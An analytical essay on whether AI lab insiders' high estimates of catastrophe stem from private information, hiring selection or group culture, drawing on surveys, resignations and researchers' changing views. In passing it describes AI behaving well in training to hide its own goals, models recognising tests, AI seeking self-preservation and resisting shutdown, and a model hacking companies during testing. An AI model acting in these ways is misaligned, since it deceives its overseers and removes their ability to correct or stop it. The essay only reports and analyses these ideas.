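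OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher that doesn't depend on people in this way by March 2028. In a blog post published the same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that more powerful AI is needed to make later AI safer, and that racing towards recursive self-improvement is risky, according to Fortune.

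Amodei went further in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* attributes his call to the series of breaches, most of which were already public. He presumably also knew Anthropic's index figures, but if those were among his private reasons, they were published five days later.

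His staff had a longer lead over the public on this than on the break-ins. Someone who worked at Anthropic from February to August could see Claude taking over more of her own work months before the figures appeared. She also knows what they leave out, such as which tasks Claude still gets wrong and whether the work it leads is any good. Of everything insiders are known to have learned early in 2026, this is the most relevant to an estimate of the chance of catastrophe within ten years.

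If she learns only that the danger will come sooner, however, her estimate for the decade can't rise above her estimate of the total risk, as the comparison with the surveys showed. To go higher, she would also have to conclude that the technology is more dangerous than she thought, and an index of automation is no evidence of whether anyone can solve alignment. That evidence would come from attempts to align models, and Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is now public. An insider may know many details behind that admission, but outsiders know the gist, and any who had assumed that the labs had a plan should already be more worried.

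Shlegeris expects insiders' information lead to shrink in the short term, because competition forces companies to release their models quickly, and then to grow if AI begins to speed up research substantially. A company that pulled far ahead this way would be under less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for its own research. Gossip might stop reaching outsiders. Companies are also increasingly selling finished products, such as coding agents, which reveal less about the underlying model. And with faster progress, a two-month delay would leave outsiders much further behind than it does now.

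An insider's high estimate would then deserve more weight than it does in 2026, because much more of what she knew would be private. Some rules already require companies to share some of this information. California's SB 53 requires them to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks from models they use internally. But officials could still be up to three months behind, which is longer than the lead Shlegeris thinks lab staff have today.

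## Did insiders become worried after gaining access, or were they worried before?

If private information explains the high estimates, insiders should have become more worried after they gained access to it. Several of the best-known insiders said they were worried about the danger long before their companies had any powerful models to keep secret. But only one of them gave odds of extinction, so these early statements don't show how worried most of them were.

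### What insiders said early on

Shane Legg put the odds of catastrophe at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011, when DeepMind was a year old, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He already worked at the lab, but it had nothing close to human-level AI, so its models cannot have frightened him. In the same interview he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He had finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, before DeepMind existed. His range is so wide, however, that his estimate could have moved from 10 to 40 percent since 2011 without contradicting it.

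By 2014 Elon Musk was warning about AI so loudly that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, invited him to a meeting, hoping to get him to tone it down. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, records that Musk had given $10 million for research on the risks. He gave the money before he, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. A donation of that size shows that he took the danger seriously, but not whether he put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent or 20 percent.

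Altman's best-known early warning is his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, from February 2015. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He argued that a system pursuing almost any goal might want resources that people are using, and could wipe them out without ill will. He recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thought it hard to have strong opinions about whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away. He ranked AI against other threats but gave no probability, and he thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, though unlikely to kill everyone.

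In June 2015 Altman went further and said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). Taken literally, the remark implies odds above 50 percent, but it sounds more like a joke than a forecast. In November 2023, eight years after helping to found OpenAI, Altman told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that things would be great. Few people had seen more of OpenAI's unreleased work by then, and he had become less worried, at least in public.

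Dario Amodei's early statements are harder to use because he was already an insider. He had worked at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI in 2016, the year he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on ways that machine learning systems can behave dangerously. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*), he said he saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful AI could not destroy humanity. But he disagreed with people, such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought this was the default outcome. He called it a "tail risk" that people should take seriously, and thought there was maybe a better than even chance that it would become clear how to make AI safe as the technology advanced.

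That last figure does not mean Amodei saw a nearly 50 percent risk of catastrophe, since people might muddle through even if safety never became clear. A tail risk is normally an unlikely one, so his range of 10 to 25 percent in 2023 looks like a real increase. The increase would need evidence with a likelihood ratio between about 5 and 16 if he meant 2 percent in 2017, or between about 2 and 6 if he meant 5 percent. He is the clearest example among the lab leaders of someone whose concern grew after gaining access.

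In 2019, before he joined Anthropic, Evan Hubinger co-wrote a paper on learned optimisation. Its central idea is that training could produce a system with goals of its own, which might behave well during training so that its developers would not change those goals. The argument was theoretical and did not depend on any lab's secrets, but the paper described a mechanism without estimating the odds of extinction. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe more than doubled from 5 percent while he was working for a philanthropic funder, before he too joined Anthropic. He said he moved partly to help shape Claude's character, which he thought could help the transition to advanced AI go well. His concern seems to have been a reason for taking the job.

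Most of these people were worried because of arguments that anyone could read, so private information is not needed to explain why they worry about AI at all. It could still explain why some of them now put the risk at 25 percent instead of 5.

### People who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known person to become alarmed while working at a company that was building these systems. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had always "kind of ignored" the threat of extinction and now thought there was a significant chance of it. He had believed for 49 of his 50 years in the field that brains were better than the computer models he was building. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. He had previously thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away and now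 thought it would take 20 years or less, according to Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*.

Hinton changed his mind partly because of what he saw in his job at Google. He said he was shocked that PaLM, a large Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long used as a test of understanding. In a broadcast interview carried by OPB in 2023, he said he had used PaLM "a year or two ago". CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* likewise quotes him particularly crediting chatbots that Google had built before OpenAI's. Google had not released those chatbots, so outsiders could not test them as he had, but it had published examples of PaLM explaining jokes when it announced the model in April 2022. By the time Hinton resigned in May 2023, anyone could ask ChatGPT to explain a joke, so he no longer had an information lead when he spoke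 out.

Hinton's other main reason for worry was never secret. Many copies of an AI model can run on different computers, and when one learns something, the others can know it immediately, whereas people have to teach each other slowly. Brown reports this argument in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, along with the argument that an AI able to set its own subgoals would soon find that more control helps with nearly everything else. Outsiders can evaluate both arguments without access to Google's models.

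Hinton's first number is also poor evidence of inside knowledge, because he based it on how little he understood. When Lazarus pressed him for the chance that AI would kill billions of people, he said that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on should say 50 percent. He called this a very sloppy summary of Pascal.

Yoshua Bengio reached a similar view at about the same time while working at a university, without a post at a frontier lab. He describes the change in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that superhuman AI could escape human control. He understood the argument but still believed that AI research was on a good path, because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT came out in November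 2022, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4, released the following March, showed clear progress at reasoning.

Bengio's new forecast for human-level AI was 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Time reports that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral" and that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Some of his evidence was private in a sense, but it came from his own research, not from OpenAI's secrets. He had spent more than two years on a method he thought might supply the reasoning that current systems lacked.

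Bengio is the most useful comparison for Hinton. Both had believed for decades that human-level AI was far off, and both changed their minds in 2022 and 2023, saying that the systems' abilities had surprised them. Only Hinton worked at a company building the largest models. His access may have alarmed him some months sooner, but Bengio's experience suggests that he would have become alarmed without it.

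Dan Hendrycks, who runs a nonprofit, moved even further. His estimate rose from about 20 percent in 2021 to more than 80 percent in 2023, which implies a likelihood ratio of at least 16. He may have overreacted to the news, or he may have been correcting an earlier mistake. Either way, a person's estimate can rise very fast even if they don't work at a frontier lab.

Jacob Coxon had both a long-standing worry about AI and inside access. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he read *Superintelligence* at school and later joined a circle of London rationalists, a community that often discusses AI risk. The release of GPT-3 in 2020 was his "wow" moment. In late 2023, a few months after joining OpenAI, he got early access to Q*. He gave it a tricky crossword and marvelled as it reasoned its way through.

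A secret model alone was probably not enough to make Coxon leave, since he stayed for more than two years afterward and kept working on pretraining, although a friend argued that this work could be dangerous for the world. He told Hindustan Times that he had worried about superintelligence but had assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI development if necessary. Meanwhile, AI improved at mathematics much faster than he had expected. Some of that progress was public, including the 2024 Google DeepMind model that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where Coxon had won a silver medal in 2016.

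Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he says he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what AI researchers say in private. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had been at Anthropic for four months, about twice as long as TechSpot reported. He had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what would happen as the pressure to win increased. He also said that models which recognise when they are being tested had become a routine part of his work. He saw this more closely than outsiders did, but developers had already published similar findings.

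Coxon's private evidence therefore seems to consist mostly of other people's opinions. International Business Times reports that he told Wired his colleagues at Anthropic used the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time". Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* adds that he moved from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and changed to safety research a week before he resigned. Even then he could not shake a "feeling of impending doom". He sounds more like someone who had stopped believing that anybody would slow down than someone who had found a frightening document.

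Paul Christiano's September 2026 statement begins "I now believe", which implies that he had changed his mind. According to Ghaffary, he attributed the very near-term risk he saw to a possible rapid acceleration in AI capabilities. OpenAI had appointed him to its nonprofit board that week, so he had probably not learned this from board papers. However, he had been advising the US government and may have seen material that the public had not. His 2023 estimate of a 46 percent chance of irreversible damage assumed that somebody had built very powerful AI, so he could have become more worried without changing that estimate, only because he expected such AI sooner.

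Similarly, some lab staff say that the pace of 2026 frightened them. People such as Nicholas Joseph saw models take over more of Anthropic's work before the company published its figures. Their reports are the best evidence that private information has recently raised concern, but they describe how fast AI is advancing, not how dangerous it is.

### People with the same access and different views

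Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton was alarmed about AI when he resigned from Google, but neither of the others quite agreed with him at the time, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. Bengio, who worked at neither Google nor Meta, soon became one of the most prominent people warning about extinction, while LeCun, who was then at Meta, did not.

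People at a single company also disagree widely. Free Press Journal reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Altman, who leads OpenAI, speaks far more hopefully. At Anthropic, signatories of the July letter disagreed about whether the current pace was already dangerous.

If two people see the same evidence and agree about how strong it is, Bayes' rule multiplies both their odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds doesn't change. Suppose a colleague who has seen all the evidence Williams has puts the risk at 5 percent. Williams's odds are then 44 times hers. If they agree about how strong the company's evidence is, his odds were already 44 times hers before either of them saw it. Their disagreement must come from something other than access to the evidence, such as their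 priors or how they interpret what they see.

A company's internal evidence could have made two employees more worried even if they still disagree about the risk. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5.2 would raise one employee's estimate of catastrophe from 1 percent to about 5 percent, and another's from 31 percent to about 70 percent. An outsider who noticed only that they disagree might wrongly conclude that the evidence was worthless.

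Two employees rarely see the same things. Williams's job is to look at what agents do when they misbehave, while a colleague who works on advertising may never read a transcript. If people with monitoring jobs consistently gave much higher estimates than equally senior colleagues elsewhere in the company, that would be some evidence that what they see is alarming. But people who already fear AI are more likely to apply for those jobs.

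Bengio asked himself why rational colleagues who share humane values disagree so strongly about the danger. He pointed to psychological causes, including confirmation bias, self-serving bias and the pain of admitting that one's life's work may be destructive, and did not exempt himself. On his account, many AI researchers have a motive to dismiss the risk, so a lab employee who comes to believe in it has overcome some resistance. This makes the change of mind more impressive, but it doesn't show whether it came from public or private evidence.

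### Do senior staff worry more because they know more?

Samuel Marks has remarked that more senior employees tend to be more worried. This is the closest thing to a direct test of private information, because senior people usually have access to more. Even if he is right, at least three other explanations could account for the pattern at Anthropic.

Anthropic's most senior people include its founders, who were worried before the company existed. In a transcript in The Singju Post, Amodei says that in 2019 and 2020 he was in a group at OpenAI that was among the first to recognise how far AI could improve with more computing power and data. That group went on to found Anthropic. Someone who joined a company of thousands in 2026 may have come for the pay or the interesting work. A company that starts with worried founders and then hires widely will have worried executives and calmer junior staff,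 even if nobody changes their mind.

Responsibility could also make senior people more afraid. An executive who has to approve a model's release must think about what happens if it goes wrong, while an engineer who improves one part of the training code can leave that question to someone else. Both may know about the same failed test, yet the executive may give a higher estimate of the risk. Her estimate might be better because she has thought harder about the problem, or she might be dwelling on the worst case because she would be blamed for it.

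The remaining explanation is survivorship, since only people who stay can become senior. Suppose a company hires 20 people, half of whom put the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent and half at 5 percent, for an average of 17.5 percent. If eight of the worried people and two of the others remain after five years, the average rises to 25 percent. Survivorship can also have the opposite effect, because worried people sometimes leave. Coxon left, Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, and Daniel Kokotajlo and other safety researchers had left OpenAI earlier. If worried people are more likely to leave, survivorship should make senior staff less worried, and the pattern Marks describes would be harder to explain without inside information or a worried founding group.

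A company could distinguish between these explanations by asking employees for an estimate when they join and every year afterwards, even if they leave.

| Explanation | What the company should find |
|---|---|
| Private information | Estimates rise after people gain access to restricted results, and rise more than those of equally senior colleagues without access |
| Founding circle | Early employees gave high estimates when they joined, and their estimates have changed little since |
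| Responsibility | Estimates rise after a promotion, even if the new job brings no new information |
| Survivorship | Individual estimates stay about the same, but calmer people leave more often |

The most valuable comparison is between staff with and without access to a project, and labs can make it whenever they restrict a project to some of their staff. OpenAI could have asked all staff for an estimate in late 2023 and again a few months later, then compared the answers of those who had used Q* with the answers of those who had not. No lab appears to have published such a comparison. Without one, even a reliable survey showing that senior staff are more worried could not establish why.

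Comparing companies would help too. At Meta, LeCun was among the most senior AI researchers and among the least worried. If concern rose with seniority at Anthropic but not at Meta or Google, the views Anthropic's founders already held would explain this better than anything senior staff learn on the job, unless Anthropic's secrets were much more alarming than its competitors'.

### An old worry with new evidence

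The best reply in favor of private information is that insiders who were already worried may have become more worried after gaining access. Someone might have put the risk at 3 percent after reading Bostrom in 2014 and at 25 percent after a decade inside a lab. They would have said both times that AI might destroy humanity, so the quotations alone would not show the change. Since Musk, Altman and Hubinger gave no early numbers, their early statements can't rule this out.

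Amodei fits the reply better than anyone. In July 2017 he discussed AI risk with a blogger, whose notes appeared as *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei thought researchers had made much more progress on getting AI to predict and act than on giving it complex goals. He thought work on goals could catch up if human-level AI took a long time, but that the risk would be much higher if it came soon because existing methods needed only extensions and a great deal of scaling.

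Two years later, Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI were measuring that trend, as more computing power and data made fairly simple algorithms better at all kinds of cognitive tasks. He had named this condition before he saw the evidence, so he can't have invented it afterwards to justify a fear he already had. By his own reasoning, he should have become more worried. He seems to have known before most people outside the company, which makes this a case of private information raising a leader's estimate.

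The same evidence should have moved Legg much less. In 2011 he gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, and at the end of that year he wrote that he was again leaving his forecast unchanged. Rapid progress in the 2020s was roughly what he had predicted, whereas Hinton and Bengio had expected to wait decades and so had much more reason to change their minds. How much insiders learn from seeing an impressive model early therefore depends on what they expected, and people who joined labs because they thought powerful AI was close had less to learn about its timing than most.

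Amodei's lead was also temporary. He recalls that his group was measuring the trend when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, which many university departments could have afforded. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which made the effect of scale visible to anyone paying attention, including Coxon, who was just finishing university. When Amodei gave his range of 10 to 25 percent in 2023, the evidence that met his condition had been public for three years. An outsider who had accepted his reasoning in 2017 could have made the same revision in 2020 without access to OpenAI's secrets.

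## Do selection and lab culture explain the estimates?

Anyone who becomes more worried while working at a lab does so among colleagues who are far from a random sample of people. People choose whether to apply to labs, whether to stay, and whether to talk about the danger in public. Each choice can raise the estimates that outsiders hear, even if nobody has private information. Each can also lower them. For example, the most frightened people may refuse to work at a lab.

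### Who joins

Some founders of each of the best-known labs already feared AI, and Shane Legg, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all gave early warnings about it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their company in 2021 and pitched it as more safety-minded than OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Estimates at such a company start high, and its founders choose the first employees.

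Lab founders often choose people they know. In a transcript on Coconote, apparently of a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one speaker, presumably Chris Olah, says he met Dario and Jared when he was 19 and visiting the Bay Area for the first time. He later sat next to Dario at Google Brain, then worked with the whole group at OpenAI. If people who have talked to each other for a decade give similar estimates of the risk, they may well have agreed before they started a company.

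Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the rationalist community are two other routes into the labs. Jacob Coxon came partly through the rationalist community. Hindustan Times reports that he lived at Newspeak House in London, where young people met to discuss technology and politics. Logan Graham, who now leads Anthropic's work on testing models for threats to national security, came to parties on its roof, and Avital Balwit, now Dario Amodei's chief of staff, visited once. But Coxon also belonged to a group that had nothing to do with fear of AI, his International Mathematical Olympiad team, and three of its six members went on to work at AI labs. One person's friends are a poor sample, and there seems to be no published count of how many lab employees came through either movement.

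The argument Coxon heard at Anthropic, that nobody else will build superintelligence responsibly, also appeals to people with a particular range of estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent would see almost nothing for a careful company to prevent, while someone who puts it at 90 percent would expect even a careful company to fail. The argument is most convincing to people who think the danger is serious and that good work could reduce it. Estimates of 10 to 25 percent are about what one would expect from such people, regardless of what they have seen since joining the lab.

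Worried people also move between labs. If many others followed Coxon from OpenAI to Anthropic over safety concerns, the average estimate would rise at Anthropic and fall at OpenAI without anybody changing their mind. This could produce the contrast he noticed between the two companies, so greater worry at Anthropic would be weak evidence that it has more alarming private information.

The people most worried about AI may never apply to frontier labs. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is unlikely to take a job training models. Labs could therefore lose applicants from both ends of the range of concern. Selection can also widen the gap between insiders and academics by changing the comparison group. A professor or professional forecaster who becomes very worried about AI may move to a job in AI safety, which lowers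 the average level of worry among the colleagues who remain.

### Who stays and who speaks

Coxon was one of the first employees to leave Anthropic over the risks of AI, while several people had left OpenAI and other companies for that reason in recent years, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* notes that other researchers who quit over safety, especially at Google, typically left after years in the job. A resignation date is therefore a poor guide to when someone began to worry.

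Resignations on this scale hardly change the average estimate inside a company. If ten people who put the risk at 70 percent left a company of 5,500 whose average was 10 percent, the average would fall by about a tenth of a percentage point. Resignations change the public debate much more, because journalists still treat people who have left as insiders. For example, reporters still quote Daniel Kokotajlo on what OpenAI's staff know, although he no longer counts towards any estimate of what they believe.

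The choice to speak is probably the strongest of these filters for ordinary employees. Andrew Trask's count of signatures on the July letter implies that Anthropic has roughly 5,500 staff. If their views were spread like those of the machine learning researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, a quarter of whom put the risk at 25 percent or more, nearly 1,400 people at Anthropic would hold an estimate as high as Amodei's. Only a handful have said so in public. A company with the same spread of views as the surveyed researchers could therefore supply far more alarming quotations than have appeared in the newspapers.

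Some worried people who speak publicly have help. Hindustan Times reports that Coxon decided on his own to leave, then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly amplified what he wrote. An engineer who thought the risk was tiny and resigned out of boredom would have no such network and probably no news coverage. Palisade's interviews have the same bias because Palisade found its subjects through its contacts.

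However, many people who are worried keep quiet or hide their names. Almost a quarter of the signatures that akrolsmir copied from the July letter were anonymous, although the letter was mildly worded and both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it. Presumably more people would want anonymity before telling a reporter that their employer might kill everyone. Coxon was not known for his views. Will DePue, a former colleague at OpenAI, described him to Hindustan Times as a "normal researcher" with the typical concerns of people who know the technology well. If DePue is right, the concern is common and Coxon was unusual in announcing it.

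This filter explains much less about the leaders. Journalists ask nearly every lab chief about extinction, so Amodei did not have to volunteer his estimate. Part of the explanation for it is instead that people who already worried about AI founded Anthropic.

### High estimates without lab access

The best way to test whether high estimates require access is to look at people who worry without it. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs effective altruism conferences, also holds a smaller, invitation-only meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes an earlier edition, with about 160 attendees, meant partly to build a professional community. Before the 2026 Summit, in February, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people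 agreed to share their answers, which had a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. Three quarters gave 14 percent or more, nine people gave at least 70 percent, and nobody gave less than 5 percent.

The typical answer at the Summit therefore matches Amodei's estimate. This doesn't show that access has no effect on the estimates, because some of the 59 probably worked at frontier labs, and the published results do not include how many. One attendee thought that only about half of five schools of thought on AI risk, one of them Anthropic's, were decently represented, but that impression doesn't establish how many lab staff were among the 59.

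The distribution of answers limits how much lab staff could have raised the median. If 30 of the 59 respondents worked at labs and gave the 30 highest answers, the median of the other 29 would still be about 14 percent, compared with 5 to 10 percent among machine learning researchers. This assumption is extreme, so the true median for attendees from outside the labs was probably closer to 25 percent.

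The question also covered every cause of extinction, whereas most of the insiders' estimates covered only AI. One respondent said that most of their probability came from the side effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction itself below 10 percent and most of the risk in disempowerment. The attendees also have friends at labs and hear rumours early. If Buck Shlegeris is right that such people are only a couple of months behind lab staff, the Summit can test only whether the last couple of months of private information matter.

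The Harvard audience is a cleaner test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that about 180 people came to a public lecture by Soares, which the organisers advertised mainly to the Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list. Of the 89 who answered the survey both before and after, 13 were retired and 22 worked outside science. The survey did not ask whether anyone worked at a frontier lab, but probably few did. Before the lecture, the respondents' median estimate was between 40 and 60 percent.

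| Group | Answers | Median | Mean | What they estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers, AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | 18% | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause |
| Harvard audience before the lecture, March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded |
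| Harvard audience after the lecture, March 2026 | 89 | 60–80% | 56.9% | As before the lecture |

People in the Harvard audience who had heard little about the arguments gave estimates about as high as those who had heard a great deal. None of these estimates can have come from inside information, and those of the people who had heard little can't have owed much to public evidence either. A high estimate alone is therefore weak evidence that someone knows much, which is a reason to ask insiders to explain their estimates.

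Both surveys show that people can reach an estimate of 25 or 50 percent without working at a lab. They don't show that working at a lab has no effect on people's estimates, because neither survey followed anyone into one. A Summit attendee who gives 25 percent today might give 40 or 10 after a year at OpenAI. The surveys also don't show that lab staff resemble Summit attendees. A lab that hires mainly for engineering skill would take on many people with the ordinary researcher's estimate of 5 or 10 percent. If the median among those hires later turned out to be 25 percent, selection in hiring could not explain it.

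The Summit survey offers a small clue about what inside access might add. Inside information bears mostly on how soon very powerful AI will arrive, and respondents who expected it sooner tended to give a higher risk. The correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timing accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in their risk estimates. Among people who already think hard about this danger, learning that AI will arrive a few years earlier may not change those estimates much. But the survey compared different people at one moment, and someone who learned something surprising about timing might react more strongly.

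### Does knowledge produce concern?

If understanding the subject makes people worried, lab staff could be right to worry without having any private information. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed experts to find out what separates the worried ones from the relaxed ones. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. The survey asked how far people agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew various technical terms, but it did not ask for their p(doom).

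Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in one tend to see AI as a controllable tool. They agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can simply turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than software. They expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

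The clusters are tendencies that overlap a good deal. Forty-three percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone may well think that the public talks too much about extinction and still want engineers to think about it more.

The worried respondents knew more of the safety literature. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will pursue certain others, such as its own survival, because they help it reach that goal. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Those more familiar with it were more likely to disagree that the risks are overstated. Likewise, 15 percent of those who knew about scalable oversight,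 the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, thought that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. On this reading, a researcher who has never met the argument about self-preservation naturally assumes that a dangerous system could be switched off, and drops that assumption once she sees why a capable system might resist. If learning the arguments does make researchers more concerned, that counts in favour of lab staff, who spend more time with them than most professors do. Their higher estimates would then come from a better grasp of material that anyone could read.

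It is just as plausible that concern leads to knowledge, because people who already fear AI read about it, while people who find the idea silly don't bother to learn its vocabulary. Similarly, few astronomers know much about horoscopes, but studying them would probably not make them believe in astrology. The safety researchers in Field's sample chose to work on safety. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. There were only about ten of them, but their high levels of both knowledge and concern could produce a good part of the correlation between the two.

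That correlation was modest anyway. For instrumental convergence it was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. In an experiment, Field also gave each participant one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about dangerous technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then asked about their beliefs again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to tell apart from chance. This counts against the idea that unfamiliarity alone keeps people from being concerned. The evidence isn't strong, since only 87 people completed this part, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a subject.

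The same puzzle is more acute for lab staff. A safety researcher at Anthropic has read more than almost anyone about how models misbehave, and she may be worried because of what she read. But she may also have chosen that work because she was already worried.

### How worry spreads in a close group

*Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that when Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic talked of "crunch time", they meant "crunch time for humanity" over the next year or two. International Business Times adds that Coxon described this as the consensus, and that his colleagues think Anthropic and its competitors are about to decide the fate of humanity. Coxon uses similar language himself, telling Hindustan Times that his time at OpenAI had felt like "the warm-up to actual crunchtime".

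Phrases like these contain no probabilities, but "endgame" implies that the decisive moves are near and that somebody will soon win or lose. A new employee who hears it every day does not have to be persuaded that the danger is close, because her colleagues talk as if everyone already knew. The phrases also fit what staff had seen. Claude's share of Anthropic's research work was rising quickly while Coxon was there, so people may have said "crunch time" because the evidence supported it. An outsider can't tell from the phrases alone whether the talk or the evidence came first.

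Conversation can raise a group's typical estimate even if nobody shares any evidence. Suppose five members of a 20-person team put the risk at 40 percent and the other 15 put it at 5 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 13.75 percent. If everyone moves halfway towards the team's mean each month, the median rises to 9.4 percent after one month and 12.7 percent after three, while the mean stays the same.

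The worried members may also be harder to move, since they have thought about the subject for longer and sound more certain. If they stay at 40 percent and only the calm majority compromises, the majority's estimate reaches about 31 percent after ten months and keeps rising towards 40. An outsider who surveyed the team then would find 20 researchers who nearly agreed, and might mistake the judgement of five people for that of 20.

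Some people outside the labs describe doing something like this deliberately. One member of the effective altruism movement, whose estimate was near 5 percent, explained it partly as deference "at a discount". They found the arguments of more worried people persuasive, arrived at a fairly high number, and then lowered it because they had doubts about the group it came from. Such an estimate depends on other people's estimates, and if those people reached theirs in a similar way, a whole community's numbers could rest on the views of a few.

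The Harvard event shows how quickly company and argument can change the estimates of people new to the subject. In roughly an hour, the audience heard a talk of about 13 minutes by Soares, a conversation in which the host raised counterarguments, and questions from the floor. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the topic before the event, nine raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them. Those who had heard a great deal rarely changed theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

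Part of the rise may be social pressure, as the study acknowledges, although the polling was anonymous. Part may be that the arguments were good. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. But a young engineer who joins a lab without having thought much about extinction resembles the newcomers in that audience, and she will hear the arguments from colleagues for years. Evan Hubinger, who had worked out his views by 2019, resembles the experts. If lab culture raises estimates, it probably does so mostly among junior staff who arrived unconcerned, and it explains little about the people whose estimates are best known.

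People in these circles have complained of pressure to agree. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent by multiplying the probabilities of several steps that would all have to happen. Soares argued that this method is biased towards low answers. One effective altruist who was sceptical of high estimates reported feeling pressure to treat Soares's argument as settling the matter, when the reasonable response was to give it some weight. The same person noticed that people who move to the Bay Area often come to think AI is more dangerous, and took this as a sign of social influence.

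A defender of the high estimates answered that the pressure outside these circles is stronger and pushes estimates down. On this account, the idea that AI systems will rise up and kill everyone sounds like the plot of a film, so most people dismiss it without considering it. They need time, concrete scenarios and friends who won't laugh before they can weigh it properly, so moving to the Bay Area would remove a bias. Both accounts predict that people who join the group will become more worried, so a rise in their estimates doesn't favor either one.

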